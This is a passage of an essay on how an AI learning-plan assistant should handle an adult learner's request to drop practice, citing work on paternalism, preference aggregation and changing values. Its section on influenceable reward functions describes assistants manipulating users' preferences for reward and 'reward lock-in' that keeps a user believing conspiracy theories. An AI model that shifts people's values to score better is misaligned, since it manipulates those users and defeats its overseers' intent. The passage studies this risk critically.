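The obvious worry is paternalism, or interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. An assistant would be paternalistic if it agreed to drop the problem sets and then gave them to her anyway under another name. It would also be poorly placed to judge what is good for her, because it has her study hours and quiz scores but may have no information about why she wants to drop the practice. If her father is ill, for example, maximising her knowledge of statistics could be bad for her, even if the quizzes measure that knowledge accurately.

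Someone who favours wellbeing can reply that an assistant may serve a user's good without taking over her decisions. It can influence her through its suggestions, explanations and default plan, and check that she has thought a choice through. If she deletes all her practice at midnight after failing a quiz, asking her to confirm the next morning is a very mild form of paternalism that many people would welcome. Only a more serious danger would justify firmer measures. Most people would, for example, accept an assistant that refused to write a plan for studying all night before a long drive.

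### What a good teacher would do

A human tutor faced with this request would probably ask what a good tutor should do, not which theory of wellbeing is true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should likewise meet the standards appropriate to their social roles. They argue that RLHF already works roughly like this. Raters judge answers by standards such as truthfulness, and the model learns those standards from their choices.

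They also say that a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants, or assume that a preference from one situation applies in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and doesn't pretend that one of them is best. It respects the values behind a request, which can matter more than the request itself, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people's interests. For the learner, this would mean noticing that her goal reflects a wish to be independent at work, and telling her how dropping the problem sets would affect it. But the assistant wouldn't assume that independence matters more than her evenings.

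Standards like these have the advantage of being public, so learners know what to expect and tutors can argue about the standards without knowing anyone's private desires. However, roles can conflict. A good assistant might drop the practice after one warning, whereas a good teacher might insist on it for a while. The accepted standards for a role can also be bad, as when people thought a good teacher beat lazy pupils.

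Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards, which can differ between systems. A deployer could therefore offer both a planner that follows instructions and a tutor that sometimes objects, and tell learners which is which. An adult who picks the tutor has agreed to some resistance, so the tutor's objections are no longer paternalistic in the usual sense. The proposal is fairly abstract, and the paper presents it as part of a research agenda rather than as a conclusive case.

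### Terms that people who disagree can accept

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for principles that people with different moral convictions could all accept as fair. Because people will keep disagreeing about morality, he argued, designers shouldn't try to find the one true moral theory and build it into machines. They could start from values that many traditions share, such as human rights, ask which rules people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or rely on democratic procedures.

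Someone who didn't know whether she would be a learner, a teacher or the owner of the company would probably want the assistant to be honest with learners about their progress and not use their anxieties to sell them a longer course. It is much less clear that she would have a rule about whether adults should finish their problem sets. Fair principles can still set the limits and determine who decides within them, even if they are too general to answer the learner's request. On a question like this, there is a good case for letting the learner decide.

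### Teachers, parents and schools

Other people may have claims too, and a natural thought is to add everyone's preferences together. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, from 1955, gives this some support. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that the assistant's do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs. If the assistant also prefers whatever everybody prefers, its utility for an outcome x has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

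U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, although Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. Suppose the learner values dropping the problem sets at +3, while her teacher and her school each value it at −2. With equal weights, the total is −1, so the problem sets stay. Doubling her weight raises the total to +2, which is enough to drop them.

A more basic problem with this sum is that it counts the beginner's interests twice, once as she sees them and once as the teacher does. The teacher loses nothing if the beginner stops practising, so the −2 is mostly a judgement about what is good for the beginner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from judgements about what is best overall. The teacher and the beginner also have different beliefs about what practice achieves. It makes more sense to ask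 what each claimant is entitled to decide than to add up their scores.

Teachers' claim to decide for a student rests on what they know, so it is strong on whether regression can come before sampling distributions and weak on whether statistics is worth the student's evenings. A sceptic could say that teachers often just defend the methods they are used to, which is a reason to check their judgement against test results but hardly a reason to prefer a beginner's judgement.

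A school that awards a qualification has an additional claim, because other people rely on the qualification. If the school certifies that a learner can analyse data, it can require her to do the problem sets even if she would rather not. Schools also care about fees and completion rates, so this claim should extend only to what the certificate requires. The school can set the standard she has to reach, but that doesn't entitle it to decide which evenings she studies or to read her private notes to the assistant. If she wants to stop, the assistant should tell her that she would be giving up the certificate and let her choose.

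Parents decide on behalf of children who can't yet judge for themselves. If the learner were ten, her wish to give up practice would count for less, because she could hardly know which possibilities she was closing off. But parents sometimes pursue their own ambitions. A father who wants his child to become an accountant might ask the assistant to hide the art courses. Parental authority exists partly to protect the child's later choices, so it is a poor justification for removing them, and it should shrink as the child grows up. No one has that authority over an adult studying for herself, so her tutor's opinion is still good evidence but can't overrule her decision.

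### When learning changes what she values

The discussion so far has assumed that her values are fixed, but a successful course might change them. People change their preferences when they learn new facts, and the informed-preference view can account for that. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's values also drift or adapt to circumstances, and that people sometimes change them deliberately, for example by practising an art to learn to appreciate it. The new preferences aren't necessarily better informed than the old ones.

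The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses the hardest cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014). One of her main examples is having a first child. A person can't know beforehand what it will be like for her, and it may change what she cares about. She doesn't know enough about the outcome to judge it properly by her present values, and it isn't clear why she should use values she doesn't have yet. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

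Taking twelve weeks of statistics is much less dramatic than having a child. Still, the learner may not be able to imagine what it is like to read a news story and see at once why its numbers don't support the headline, and she could come to enjoy exercises she now dreads. One objection to Paul is that we can learn a lot about such experiences from other people. The assistant could pass on accounts from former learners, as long as it includes some who quit and were glad they did. It could also offer a two-week trial.

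Paul focuses on a single big choice. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a more gradual process, in which someone works towards a value that she doesn't yet fully have. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she hopes to come to love classical music. Since she doesn't love it yet, she keeps herself going in other ways, such as aiming for a good grade or promising herself a treat at the end of a symphony. She knows these aren't the real reasons to listen, but she can't yet grasp the real ones as well as a music lover does. Callard calls this kind of reason proleptic, because it anticipates a value the person is trying to acquire.

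This might describe the learner in week six. She has only weak reasons to do the problem sets because the better ones come with understanding. If the assistant takes her reluctance as her true preference, it will treat a preference that is still changing as settled. A small reward or an easier week might serve her better than deleting the practice. But the same request could come from someone who took up statistics to please her manager and has realised that she doesn't care about it. The assistant can ask whether she wishes she felt like practising or wishes she had never started.

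Callard's idea is also easy to abuse. Cult recruiters can say that you will value the group once you have joined, and they may be right, since members are often grateful afterwards. So a prediction of gratitude isn't enough. The learner should already be trying to acquire the value, and she should be free to stop.

People can also come to want less because more seems out of reach, which philosophers call having adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used this idea to argue against measuring people's welfare by how satisfied they are, because people who have lived with deprivation may ask for very little. If teachers told the learner for years that she was bad at maths, her wish for an easier plan could be an adaptation to that. The assistant could cause a similar change, because an ordinary problem set may seem unreasonable to her after several weeks of very easy plans.

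On the other hand, dismissing what someone wants as adaptive is condescending, and people often adjust sensibly to real limits. Accepting that she has only five hours a week is not a distortion. The assistant can avoid making this judgement by widening her options and seeing whether her preference changes. It might give her one hard problem with plenty of help. If she solves it and still wants to stop, she probably isn't just avoiding failure.

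### Preferences that the assistant can change

An assistant can make people easier to satisfy by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), to score an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. They replace this function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach.

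Here is an invented version for the learner. At the moment, a week with problem sets is worth −1 to her and a light week is worth +1. After four weeks of problem sets she would come to like them, and from then on a hard week would be worth +2 and a light one −1. The total value of a twelve-week plan depends on which tastes the builder uses:

| Plan | Her tastes at the time | Her present tastes | The tastes she could acquire |
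|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve hard weeks | 12 | −12 | 24 |
| Twelve light weeks | 12 | 12 | −12 |

The light plan better suits her present tastes, while the hard one better suits the tastes she could acquire. Scoring each week by her tastes at the time gives a tie, but only because both plans last twelve weeks. The light plan would win 8 to 4 over eight weeks, and the hard plan would win 28 to 20 over twenty.

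Suppose the assistant could also spend the first week, a light one, persuading her that software has made practice pointless. If each light week after that is worth +3 to her, twelve light weeks score 1 + 11 × 3 = 34, more than either of the other plans. Training on her satisfaction over the whole course would therefore favour the persuasion. Training on one week at a time would remove the incentive to persuade her, but also any incentive to give her the four hard weeks.

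Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health is easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. She would then be truly satisfied with eating habits that might have horrified her at the start.

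Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can still give an assistant a reason to influence her, because it can reward the assistant for stopping those preferences from changing. In another of the paper's examples, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist if the assistant shows him conspiracy theories, and he returns to his old views if it stops. If he already believes the theories when the assistant learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing them to him so that he doesn't change back. The researchers call this reward lock-in. In the learner's case, the assistant would give her light plans for ever, so she would never have the hard weeks in which her tastes would have changed.

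Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences. Each definition either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious as to be impractical, in many settings making it best for the assistant to do nothing. The mathematics alone may also not distinguish good influence from bad. The table above, for example, would look the same if the hard weeks were an initiation into a cult. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose values are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

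A builder should avoid rewarding the assistant for satisfaction it can produce by changing what the learner wants. It would be better to ask her at the start which changes she hopes for and judge the plans partly by the skills she names. She also needs to be able to revise that list later, or it becomes another kind of lock-in.

### Three proposals for personal assistants

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) proposes giving each person a model that emulates her values and personality, in place of a general chatbot. The model would keep training on her messages, notes and corrections. It would ask her when unsure and learn from her answers, until it needed her for only a few difficult questions a day. Gwern says it should amplify her rather than replace her, and help her develop her ideals without steering her in any way that doesn't derive from her. He suggests designing for a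 cost of over $1,000 a month. The essay reports no results, and Gwern rates his confidence in the idea only as "possible". He planned to try a simple prototype on his own writing in summer 2026.

The appeal for the learner is loyalty, since no school or company would have a say in her assistant's values. But it isn't obvious how an emulation of her should respond to her request. If she tends to give up hard things when she is tired, a faithful copy would probably agree to drop the practice. Gwern wants the model to do what she would do, only better, and under his principles the standard for "better" has to come from her. The model would therefore have to ask her which of her two wishes should take priority. That is a sensible question, but an assistant could ask it without emulating her. A model trained on her past could also be slow to adapt as she changes, although continual training should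 help.

*Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, describes tools to help people make decisions they will later endorse. One is a personalised tutor that agrees a purpose with the learner, writes a curriculum and regularly reassesses it. Another, called a guardian angel, watches for actions that conflict with the user's stated values. Depending on how serious the problem seems, it can do nothing, show a subtle cue, ask a gentle question, give an explicit warning or, if the user has opted in, alert someone they trust.

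When the learner asks to drop the problem sets, such a tool would probably ask a question and suggest putting off the decision. This suits her case well because she may be reacting to one bad week. But later endorsement is hard to measure. For a related tool that recommends things to read, Forethought suggests asking people a few days afterwards whether something was worthwhile and checking their answers against other evidence, though it admits that people may find this hard to judge. Manipulation can also produce later endorsement, as it did with Alice's assistant. Forethought explicitly opposes tools that manipulate people, but a high endorsement score wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

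Forethought also recognises that guardian angels could seem paternalistic, and suggests presenting them as a way to catch silly mistakes. Changing the description does little to address the worry. It would help more to let the learner decide in advance how strongly the assistant may object, and to let her turn the objections off.

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), by Kirk and colleagues, starts from society's perspective. It sets out the benefits and risks of personalised language models and proposes governing the models through three tiers of restrictions and requirements. For a learning-plan assistant, the law might set the outer limits, the school or company might add course requirements, and the learner might decide everything else. Her request would conflict with the school's requirements if she needs the certificate, but the decision would be hers if she is studying for herself.

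This gives schools and the law a clear role, which they lack when an assistant answers only to its user. It also makes it clearer who is responsible for each rule. But limits alone don't determine whether the assistant should agree at once, warn her or suggest something easier. They can also be unfair, for example if a school's rules suit only its typical student. So the approach works best when combined with an account of how the assistant should behave within the limits, and Forethought's graded responses are a reasonable candidate.

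### How to answer her

The assistant should begin by asking what is wrong with the problem sets. If they take too long, it can halve them, and if she is still lost at sampling distributions, it can return to that topic first. If she still wants to drop them, it should tell her that without them she will probably learn to follow a colleague's analysis but not to do her own. It should then remove them and offer to change the goal in her profile to match, so that she doesn't expect the plan to teach her more than it will. It doesn't need to raise the matter every week after that.

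This answer holds whether or not preferences constitute wellbeing. She is an adult, the stakes are modest and she can bring the problem sets back later, so even someone who puts her wellbeing first has little reason to overrule her. The case would be different if she were a child, or if patients might one day depend on her calculations.

The decision would also be harder if she had told the assistant in week one not to let her drop the practice, whatever she said later. Like Alice, she would have given two conflicting instructions. The earlier one deserves some weight, because she may have foreseen this mood. The assistant could remind her of it, keep the problem sets for one more week and remove them if she asks again. She could choose the length of the delay in advance. But she should always be able to cancel the instruction eventually, since she is the one who has to do the work.
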